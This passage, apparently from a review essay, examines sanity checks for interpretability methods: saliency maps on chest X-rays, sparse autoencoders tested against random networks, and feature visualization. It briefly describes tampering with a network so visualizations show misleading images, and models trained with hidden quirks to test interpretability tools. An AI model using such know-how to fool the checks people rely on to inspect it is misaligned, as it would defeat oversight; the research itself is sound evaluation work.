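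The criteria also conflict with each other. An edge detector, which ignores the network, would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible. XRAI had the best repeatability on both datasets but was one of the two methods that failed the weight test on both. Arun and colleagues acknowledged that two networks need not have the same explanation. If two equally accurate networks rely on different parts of the lung, faithful maps of them should differ. Repeatability matters more to a hospital, where a heatmap that changes after a routine software update would be confusing even if both versions were correct.

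### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Comparing saliency maps with trained locators is a demanding test, but it doesn't show how closely two experts would agree. Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured that agreement in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022). Two radiologists outlined ten conditions on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then outlined the same conditions, and the researchers scored both these outlines and the saliency maps against the first pair's outlines.

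The evaluation used two scores. The first divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover, so two outlines of 100 pixels with 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33. The second, the hit rate, comes from the pointing game and depends only on the saliency map's hottest point.

Of seven methods, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best. On average it was still 24.0% worse than the radiologists by overlap and 29.4% worse by hit rate. It was significantly worse on five of the ten conditions by the first score and on seven by the second. The results varied a great deal between conditions:

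- For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM was 76.2% worse by overlap and 65.9% worse by hit rate.
- For support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, the network was excellent at telling whether one was present (an AUC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). But the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time, against more than 90% for the radiologists.
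- For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by 128.1% on overlap. It also beat them on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

The result for consolidation depends as much on the radiologists as on the maps. Overlap cannot exceed 1, so if the maps scored more than twice as high, the radiologists' overlap with each other was below 0.44. Radiologists disagree about where a hazy patch ends. The maps did not significantly beat the radiologists on any condition by hit rate, which does not depend on exact borders.

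Low resolution is part of the problem. When a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid is stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels across. The maps did worse on small, long or irregular abnormalities, and often merged separate ones into a single blob.

Saporta and colleagues also found that the overlap was higher when the network was more confident and suggested that maps might be safer to use in those cases. But for this analysis, they blanked the map whenever the network's confidence was below a cut-off. A blank map has no overlap, so some of the correlation comes from the procedure. In a separate analysis using hit rate, on images where the condition was present, they found the correlation for only four of the ten conditions.

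A low score doesn't show whether the method or the network is at fault, as with the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Arun and colleagues gave the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A tube therefore suggests that a patient has the condition, but much of it lies outside the outline of the disease. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would highlight it and score lower. Saporta and colleagues accepted that they could not tell which was at fault, and concluded only that people should not use the maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of an image.

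### Changing the prediction but not the map

Zhang and colleagues objected that the earlier criteria tested methods in general, not whether a particular program's maps change with its predictions. In work published online in November 2023, they searched for tiny changes to an X-ray that would flip the network's prediction but not change the map. For one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1% to 2%, but the X-ray and the heatmaps looked the same. Across the test images, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while the average SSIM between the maps before and after was at least 0.76 for all seven methods.

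They then did the reverse, making small changes to the X-ray that moved the hot area of the map towards a square in the top right corner without affecting the network's accuracy. The constant-shift test had done something similar with its hand-drawn cat.

The researchers summarized each method by the correlation between the change in prediction and the change in map, which was at most 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second. These low correlations are less informative than they look, because the search was set up to find images where the prediction and the map did not change together. The experiments establish that such images exist and that the changes can be very small, but they don't show how often an ordinary X-ray has this problem.

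The test on a commercial prototype is harder to dismiss. The researchers had no access to its weights, so they altered X-rays to cause errors in their own networks, then ran the prototype on the altered images. Its average AUC fell by 8.6%, but its heatmaps stayed nearly the same, with an SSIM above 0.88. The heatmaps would have given a radiologist little sign that the predictions had become less reliable.

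Two physicians also tried to pick the altered X-ray from each of 270 pairs. One was right on 63 pairs and the other on 121. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that the changes are hard to see, but guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and 63 is too far below that to be chance. Unless the physicians could decline to answer, the one who got 63 right probably noticed a difference but mistook the altered image for the original.

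### Whether doctors should rely on the maps

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021, *The Lancet Digital Health*) argued that doctors should not rely on such explanations when making decisions about individual patients. The validation studies support this argument. Even a method that usually marks the right area will sometimes mark the wrong one, and a doctor with a single patient's map has no way to tell whether it is correct.

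Babic and colleagues made a related argument about explanations of medical AI in general in *Science* in July 2021. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they wrote that explanations produced after the fact give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better. The opaque network still makes the decision. Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* (2021) summarized their advice as a warning against designing medical systems to supply an explanation with every result.

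Still, some people argue that the EU's data protection law gives patients a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and many hope that explanations will help doctors trust accurate software. Cynthia Rudin, whom Arun and colleagues cite, argues instead that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She disputes that such models have to be less accurate.

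There is little evidence on whether heatmaps help doctors. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study of diabetic eye disease by Sayres and colleagues, in which integrated gradients maps did not improve doctors' performance beyond what the network's prediction alone achieved. Ankur Taly, one of the inventors of integrated gradients, co-wrote that study. Arun and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, perhaps for the same reasons that machine learning researchers liked it.

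Those who find the maps useful mostly want them for other purposes, such as finding an abnormality without paying radiologists to outline it in training images. Arun and colleagues recommended training a network to locate the disease if a hospital needs its location, and their locators did much better than the maps. But training a locator requires radiologists to mark thousands of images, while the classifier behind a saliency map needs only a label for each. For a rare disease or a small hospital, a rough map may be the only affordable option.

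Another use is as input to a further program. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes how Spagnolo and colleagues used features of saliency maps to improve the detection of brain lesions. More of the lesions their system reported were real. This use doesn't require anyone to interpret the map, and it is easy to check by measuring whether detection improves.

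The third use is checking a model before anyone relies on it. Hospitals and companies already use heatmaps for quality assurance. Saporta and colleagues thought that researchers had used them successfully to develop and understand models, but objected to using a map to confirm a decision about one patient. Heatmaps may be of limited use even for checking models, since in 2022 experiments by Adebayo's group on hand and knee X-rays, they helped only with faults that the researchers already suspected.

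### How often medical papers check their maps

Nobody seems to have counted how often clinical AI papers use each saliency method, or how many of those papers validate the maps. The closest evidence comes from glaucoma researchers, who wrote in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* that several papers use heatmaps to analyse networks that diagnose glaucoma without systematically evaluating the maps, and that they had found only a few such evaluations for other diseases. Saporta and colleagues' paper has at least 214 citations in the Scopus database, so medical researchers do know of the problem.

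Practice varies between papers. In *Deep learning in rare disease. Detection of tubers in tuberous sclerosis complex*, researchers trained networks to recognize brain scans with tubers, the growths typical of a rare genetic disease. They wrote that the maps "showed that the deep learning algorithm was focusing on tubers", and they published the maps for all 436 test images, so readers can at least check that they did not pick only the best ones. But they used the match between map and tuber as evidence about the network, the inference that Saporta and colleagues warned against.

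*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which describes a tuberculosis detector for US-bound immigrants and refugees, is more careful. It examines a small selection of Grad-CAM and XRAI maps and calls this step "primarily exploratory" because there were no expert markings to compare the maps with.

A few papers include a blinded check. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 heatmaps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Of the standard network's Grad-CAM maps, 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core. The researchers were promoting a rival design, so they had a reason to hope that these maps would do badly.

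## The same test applied to sparse autoencoders (2023 to 2026)

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. Since 2023, one of their most popular tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns the numbers inside a language model into a list of items that people can read and label. Such a list can persuade people for the same reason that a heatmap of a bird can, so several groups have repeated the 2018 test, comparing results from trained networks with results from random ones.

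### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token by a list of numbers, its activations, with one number per unit. A single unit rarely has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to store than units, so it gives each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of units. This can work because only a few concepts come up at a time.

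An SAE tries to recover those directions. It is a small network with a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the list of activations. If x is the list of activations for one token, then:

strength of item i: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

reconstruction: x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The encoder, made up of the w's and c's, determines when each item fires and how strongly. The decoder holds the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, which together form the dictionary. Many papers call the items features or latents. To train the SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations, and adjust the SAE (but not the language model) to reduce:

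loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term makes the SAE use few dictionary directions at a time. Suppose a layer has two units, the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly with the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the single direction. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token.

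Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 units of a one-layer language model, using activations from 8 billion tokens. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 items. As with saliency maps, nobody had a correct answer to compare the results with. They looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working, like error on new data in ordinary machine learning, but found none that was satisfactory.

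### How one language model grades another's dictionary

At first, Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement most. One of them scored single units and dictionary items on how well he could explain their firing, without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for units and 12 for items, and the team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. But he could score only 162 units and items in total, and a dictionary can have tens of thousands of items.

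Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced an automatic alternative in May 2023. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes its version step by step:

1. Collect 64-token fragments of text and find the 20 on which the item fires most strongly.
2. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the item's strength on each token, and ask for a description of when it fires.
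3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ask it to predict the strengths on ten other fragments, five on which the item fires strongly and five picked at random.
4. Take the correlation between the predicted and true strengths as the score.

Later versions ask the second model a yes-or-no question instead of having it predict strengths, which takes less compute. In detection, the model decides whether each passage contains a token that fires the item. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that fire the item. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

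All of these scores measure how well a short description predicts where an item fires. An item that fires on the word "small" and nowhere else would get a nearly perfect score, although a text search for "small" would find the same places without a language model.

### Anthropic's control in 2023

Bricken and colleagues knew that activations reflect the text as well as the model, so an SAE might find interesting features that come from the text alone. To check, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained language model, which kept the weights' values but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

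Many of the items it found fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

This is the parameter randomization test in a new setting, and Anthropic ran it in its first major paper on the method. But the comparison covered only a one-layer model and relied on reading the items, which the researchers invited readers to judge for themselves. It was still unknown whether the automatic scores would show the same difference in larger models.

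### Random networks with similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The four researchers, at the University of Bristol, used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs that used 32 items per token on the activations passing between layers. The dictionaries had 64 times as many items as there were activations. They compared five versions of each model:

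| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | every weight, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | every weight except those that turn tokens into numbers and back |
| Step 0 | every weight, as it was before training began |
| Control | the input: a trained model gets a new random list of numbers each time a token appears |

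A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. In the first four versions, but not in the control, a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 items, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of them. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Measures of reconstruction followed a similar pattern. Heap and colleagues wrote that random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and that the gap narrowed as the models got larger, which may explain why the difference seemed clear in a one-layer model.

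The scores also barely changed with the quality of the dictionary. In one check, the SAE had a dictionary only twice as large as the list of activations and could use four items per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than those of the larger SAEs, but its automatic scores were about the same, whether the model was trained or random.

One common measure replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how much worse the language model predicts the next token. It was not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts very badly either way, so the result is meaningful only for the trained model.

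The paper was first titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The title that the machine learning conference ICLR listed in 2026 shifts the emphasis from the method to the measures, which fits the conclusion better. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that the items reflect learned computation, and they call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies". They say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

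### What the text contributes

A random network can yield readable items because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose a tiny model represents "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "tax" as (−1, −1), and a random layer turns any pair (a, b) into (2a + b, b − a). The three words become (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−3, 0). Because "cat" becomes (2, −1) every time, an SAE can learn a separate item for it. In the control, "cat" gets a new starting vector at each occurrence, so the SAE has no recurring direction to find.

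Heap and colleagues argued from a simple model that if activations are a sum of a few directions out of many, multiplying them by any matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions. To test whether random layers also add structure, they passed artificial data through a small random network and measured how many features an SAE needed to describe the output. The output was fairly sparse even when the input was plain noise, so random layers may create some of the structure an SAE finds. The paper did not determine whether preserving or creating structure matters more in language models.

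Heap and colleagues' explanation makes sense of a result that seems to contradict theirs. A 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts are tied to rare words. "Serendipitous", for example, is both uncommon and meaningful, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to any one symbol.

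People who work with SAEs replied that the result was less surprising than it sounded, since Anthropic had already reported single-token items in a random model, and these are the easiest items to describe. Heap and colleagues' published examples support this. The sample is small, but all nine items shown for the random versions of the largest model fire on a single word or fragment, regardless of its meaning. One fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its automatic description is about people or things that have authority over something.

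Simple items can also be real, because a trained model has to represent which word it is reading, and an item for that word correctly describes part of its activations. Bricken and colleagues found single-token items in their trained model too, mostly with small dictionaries, and were puzzled because the model did not seem to need them. With a larger dictionary, an apparently single item for the letter P split into many, each for P in a different context and with a different effect on the model's predictions. A single-token item in a trained model may therefore be a coarse version of more specific items. The automatic score cannot distinguish such an item from one found in a random model.

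### Measures that tell the networks apart

Heap and colleagues expected the items from trained models to be more abstract and looked for a metric that would show this. They used entropy to measure how widely an item's total activation spreads over different tokens. Hedström and colleagues had already applied entropy to the scores in a saliency map.

An item that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on "kind", "gentle", "generous" and "warm" has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

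Entropy does not work as a measure on its own, because the control had the highest entropy. Its items fired on unrelated tokens, and their descriptions failed. Plotting entropy against the automatic score for each item is more useful. In the random versions of the largest model, items that fired on more kinds of token generally had worse descriptions. The trained model also had items that fired on many different tokens and still had good descriptions, which an average over all items hides.

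Entropy can also miss abstraction. An item that fires on "bank" only when the text is about money would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that fires on every "bank". Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and do not treat it as a direct measure of abstractness.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, ran a similar comparison on a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. The automatic scores were only slightly higher for the trained model than for a random one. The trained model did clearly better on most tests that use labelled data, such as sparse probing, which checks whether one or a few features can distinguish, say, positive reviews from negative ones. The random model did better on one test, which measures whether removing certain features disrupts a classifier for one category without affecting the others. This reversal may not mean much, since *SAEBench*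 cautions that its tests were meant for comparing SAEs on the same model and that classifiers built on a random model start from a much lower accuracy.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

A year later, another group kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reasoned that an SAE's discoveries consist of the directions it learns and the patterns in which its items fire. If the usual tests detect those discoveries, an SAE with random directions or random firing patterns should do much worse. They built three random controls:

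- Random directions: the decoder stays at its random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Near-random directions: the decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.
- Random encoder: what each item responds to is fixed at random, and only its threshold and its direction can change.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using a middle layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 items, about 160 of which fired per token. They repeated the experiment on a later Gemma layer and on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B.

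Besides reconstruction and automatic scoring, they used sparse probing and RAVEL, a test of causal editing. In RAVEL, a researcher replaces the values of some of the features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

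These are the results for one common type of SAE (BatchTopK) on the middle layer of Gemma, averaged over three runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, best item | Probing, best five items | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Near-random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
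| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues wrote that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs, though "close" would be a fairer word for most of the results. They cited control scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both tasks. Those two control scores come from different controls, each the best on its own task, and no single control matched the trained SAE on everything. Across all the layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

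A close score is still a problem for the tests. Guessing scores 0.5 in probing, so the best item in a dictionary with random directions achieved most of the trained dictionary's gain over guessing. The researchers suggested that the size of the dictionary helps. Probing picks the item that best separates the two categories, and the highest of 73,728 random numbers is typically about four standard deviations above the average, so some items will separate positive from negative reviews by luck.

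The causal editing results are harder to interpret because an edit that does nothing leaves everything else intact, so it should score about 0.5. One of the controls on Llama evidently failed to train, since its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same type. On the later layer of Gemma, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Those two settings therefore provide little evidence about any dictionary, trained or random. The middle layer of Gemma is the informative case, and there only the near-random control performed comparably to the trained SAEs.

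### How random the controls are

The near-random control produced the most striking results, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that, with 2,304 activations, the chance that a given concept's direction falls within the allowed range of any item is practically zero. That is correct for a close match, but an item can be useful without one. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can have the form:

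0.8 × start + 0.6 × any direction at right angles to the start

With so many dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to almost every concept. Training can therefore turn an item until its cosine with a chosen concept is about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 by chance, so an SAE under this constraint can still learn a good deal.

The researchers also tried tighter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, the near-random control's probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and its editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, while explained variance dropped from 0.785 to 0.691. Even at that limit, an item can have a cosine of about 0.31 with a learned direction.

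A similar objection applies to the automatic scores. On a sample of 200 items, the trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the near-random control 0.88. But these scores depend on when an item fires, which the encoder determines, and the near-random control's encoder learned freely. The random encoder is the only control that fixes the firing patterns, and only about 30% of its items scored above 0.7. So the automatic score does respond to whether an SAE has learned when its items should fire, though it is surprising that even that many items with random firing patterns got a passable description.

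The random directions used as a control in the table carry some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to have the same spread as real activations. When they drew them uniformly from all possible directions instead, explained variance fell to 0.430 and probing accuracy to 0.669.

### A dictionary with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the correct number of latents active.

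When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one of them found 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

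This shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong parts, but reconstruction quality can still be useful for comparing SAEs. The researchers also ran the four types, at two settings each, on a newer artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations between concepts. Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by how well they recovered the true directions, with only one neighbouring pair swapped. Even so, the directions in the SAE with the highest explained variance (95%) matched the true ones only partly, with an average cosine of 0.83.

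On the language models, TopK lost its advantage, and its random controls were again close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attributed TopK's success on artificial data to the simplicity of the setup.

Like the inventors of the 2018 tests, they presented their results as a criticism of how people evaluate the method, not the method itself. They recommended that anyone who proposes a new SAE train all three controls alongside it, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap on each test instead of a single pass or fail.

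### Controls in papers from 2026

Other papers from 2026 use random controls to different degrees. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk, so that researchers can check whether interpretability tools find it. A language model that is told the quirk reads the labels of SAE items and rates how well they point to it. Because such a judge could find a connection in almost any list of labels, the researchers also had each judge rate models with an unrelated quirk, and counted only scores above the noise floor this gave.

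Each floor is unreliable because it is based on seven scores. The researchers acknowledge that some floors were higher than every control score and others were lower than several. A floor is still a better safeguard than a fixed passing mark because it measures how the judge would score the wrong model.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model whose units are sparse, so that no separate SAE is needed. It reports an automatic score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.667 for one with the same number of units. These comparisons show that the gain comes from sparsity, not size. But all of the models are trained. After the Bristol results, a reader would also want a comparison with a random sparse model, which might also have many units that fire on single words.

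The practice has also spread beyond SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) examined a proposal to remove part of the output of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Some researchers considered this part redundant because it points in the same direction as information the token already has. In nine models, between 48% and 63% of this alignment also appeared when the output was compared with information from a random earlier token, so the raw alignment figure was misleading.

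Basavaraj and Kumar then trained small models with the proposed removal built in, and others that removed a random direction instead. Over eight pairs of runs, the proposed removal lowered the prediction error slightly, and the random one made no detectable difference. The control weakened part of the original argument and strengthened the rest, which a single pass-or-fail test could not have shown.

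### Feature visualization

The constant-shift test also has a descendant in mechanistic interpretability. Feature visualization is meant to show what a unit in an image classifier responds to. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly, until a picture emerges, such as a pattern of feathers. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined how far people can trust these pictures. Been Kim, who worked on all three saliency tests, was a co-author.

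They first built a network in which the pictures were wrong. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. They trained a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and connected the three so that a new unit A takes its value from F for photographs and from D otherwise. With a large constant k, one way to do this is:

A = ReLU(D − k × E) + ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

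If k is 100, a photograph of a feather with F = 5, D = 0 and E = 1 makes the first term 0, so A is 5. A synthetic picture with F = 1, D = 8 and E = 0 makes the second term 0, so A is 8. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but an image optimized to excite it will show a doughnut.

The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an older image classifier, and could make the pictures show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right 99.5% of the time. A second method needed no detector. Synthetic pictures activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that activate only above a high threshold. All 512 units in one layer of another network then produced nearly identical pictures, and its accuracy did not change.

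Someone would have to tamper with the network to do this, as with the hand-drawn cat in the constant-shift experiment. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary networks. They argued that if a picture explains how a unit responds to photographs of cats, the network should process the picture much as it processes those photographs. At each layer, they measured how similarly the network processed two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a synthetic picture paired with a photograph. They found that the network mostly processes synthetic pictures differently from photographs, and concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

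That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. An exaggerated picture could activate unusual units in earlier layers and still correctly show that a unit responds to feathers. But the result does show that nobody can assume the picture and the photograph activate the unit for the same reason. The researchers also proved that the method is reliable only for someone who already knows a great deal about the network, though they still consider it useful for exploring what units represent.

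### Which claims about dictionaries survive

The results from random networks undercut the inference that a dictionary with a high average score contains learned concepts. They do not show that trained and random language models contain the same things, since the two differed on labelled data, on token entropy and in chess. In 2023, people could see the difference by reading the items.

The random dictionaries also weaken the inference that an SAE has found the model's own concepts because it reconstructs the activations, supports probing or allows edits. In Gemma's middle layer, directions that had stayed close to random supported edits as well as learned directions did. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses those directions, though it is still evidence that the edit works, which may be all an engineer needs.

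Neither kind of control tests a detailed claim about a single item. Bricken and colleagues found an item that fires on DNA sequences, and switching it off made the language model worse at predicting the letters that followed. When they fixed items at a high value, the model wrote text that fit the items' descriptions. The SAE was trained only on the activations, with no information about how later parts of the model used them, so this agreement cannot come from the text alone. A random model could not provide such evidence, because its predictions are meaningless with or without the item. But this check takes work for each item, and nobody has done it for a whole dictionary of 73,728.

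Some of the other evidence for individual features would also need a control. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models from different random starts and found that a feature in one typically had a close counterpart in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. They took this as a sign that the features are more than artefacts of the SAE. That may be right, but SAEs trained on two models with random weights would probably both find a feature for the word "small" if the models were given the same text.

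## What the cases share, and how good a guide they are to mechanistic interpretability

People who argue about mechanistic interpretability often cite the saliency tests as a precedent. How good a guide the tests are depends on which findings they had in common, who ran them, and whether research on the insides of language models has the same weaknesses as saliency research.

### Three tests, different verdicts

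This table compares the main methods on the three tests. A good method's map stays the same in the constant-shift test and changes in the randomization tests.

| Method | Constant shift | Randomization | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | same | changed | no better than random |
| Gradient × input | changed | signs changed, outline stayed | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | depends on the reference image | signs changed, outline stayed | no better than random |
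| Guided backpropagation | same | barely changed | no better than random |
| Grad-CAM | same, by the derivation | changed | beat the gradient map in a 2019 rerun |
| Guided Grad-CAM | same, by the derivation | barely changed, but a reviewer doubted the maps | not tested |
| SmoothGrad, on gradient maps | same | changed | no better than random |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradient maps | same, by the derivation | not tested | far better than random |
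| PatternAttribution | same | failed a weight reset in 2020 | not tested |

The 2017 experiment did not include Grad-CAM, but the construction implies that Grad-CAM's maps would not change. The new biases cancel the shift in the first layer, so the last convolutional layer has the same activations and gradients as before, and Grad-CAM uses only those. The same reasoning applies to Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-Squared.

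The gradient map and guided backpropagation had the same result on two tests and opposite results on the third. Someone who knew only the constant-shift test would have kept guided backpropagation and worried about integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did much worse on the randomization tests.

The tests can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they check different properties. The constant-shift test catches maps that change with something that has no effect on the network's output, while the randomization tests catch maps that don't reflect something the output depends on. ROAR checks whether the top-ranked pixels carry information that a new network needs. A map can depend on the right things and still rank the pixels badly, as the gradient map seems to do.

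Grad-CAM is the only method in the table with a good result on all three tests, but the evidence for it is limited. One of the three results is a derivation, one of the four similarity measures in the randomization tests gave an unfavourable result, and ROAR is biased toward blurry maps. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods but still did clearly worse than radiologists.

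### Who ran the tests, and with what

The twelve people who wrote the three test papers did not form three independent groups. All four who wrote the ROAR paper had worked on the constant-shift paper. Julius Adebayo worked on the constant-shift and randomization papers, and Been Kim worked on all three. Kim had also helped invent SmoothGrad, and Martin Wattenberg, another of its inventors, gave feedback on the randomization paper.

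The next table compares these tests with the 2025 study of random language models by Heap and colleagues. The delay is the time between the first public version of a method and the first public version of the paper that tested it.

| Test | Authors' employers | Tie to the criticized methods | Materials | Delay | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Google Brain, TU Berlin | same company as integrated gradients | small networks trained on MNIST | 8 months for integrated gradients | a rerun by an unconnected researcher in 2022 |
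| Randomization | mostly Google Brain | Kim co-invented SmoothGrad; none invented guided backpropagation | public Inception v3 weights, open code | almost 4 years for guided backpropagation | two inventors of integrated gradients in 2018, LRP's inventors in 2022 |
| ROAR | Google Brain | Kim co-invented SmoothGrad | public photographs, open code, 2,700 trained networks | about 1 year for SmoothGrad | critiques and repairs by other groups from 2021 |
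| Random language models | University of Bristol | did not invent SAEs | open Pythia models | over 1 year for Anthropic's SAE paper | informal comments from SAE users |

The people who corrected these methods were outsiders to different degrees. Those who corrected guided backpropagation had no part in developing it. Those who corrected integrated gradients were colleagues of its inventors at the same company, and one of SmoothGrad's inventors helped to correct that method.

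Some of the testers stood to gain from the results. Kim helped publish a result against her own method, but she also had ties to the methods that did best on ROAR. The public SmoothGrad code contained SmoothGrad-Squared, and VarGrad came from the 2018 workshop paper on randomization, which she co-wrote. Kindermans and colleagues had helped invent PatternAttribution, which did best in their constant-shift test. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to value reruns by groups with no method in the comparison.

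Critics of the tests had similar interests, since most were defending their own methods. Among the main critics of the randomization tests, Yona and Greenfeld are an exception. The two sides also seem to have been on good terms. Sundararajan and Taly, who also worked at Google, thanked Adebayo and Kim for helpful discussions in their June 2018 reply, and the October paper took up their point about signs. The saliency episode is therefore weak evidence of how a field responds to critics without friendly ties to it.

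Adebayo and colleagues needed little special access. They used a public copy of Inception v3 and saliency code that a Google team had released, and a student with one good computer could probably have done most of their experiments. ROAR took much more computing, because Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, 900 of them on versions of ImageNet. They also chose their methods partly by whether open code existed.

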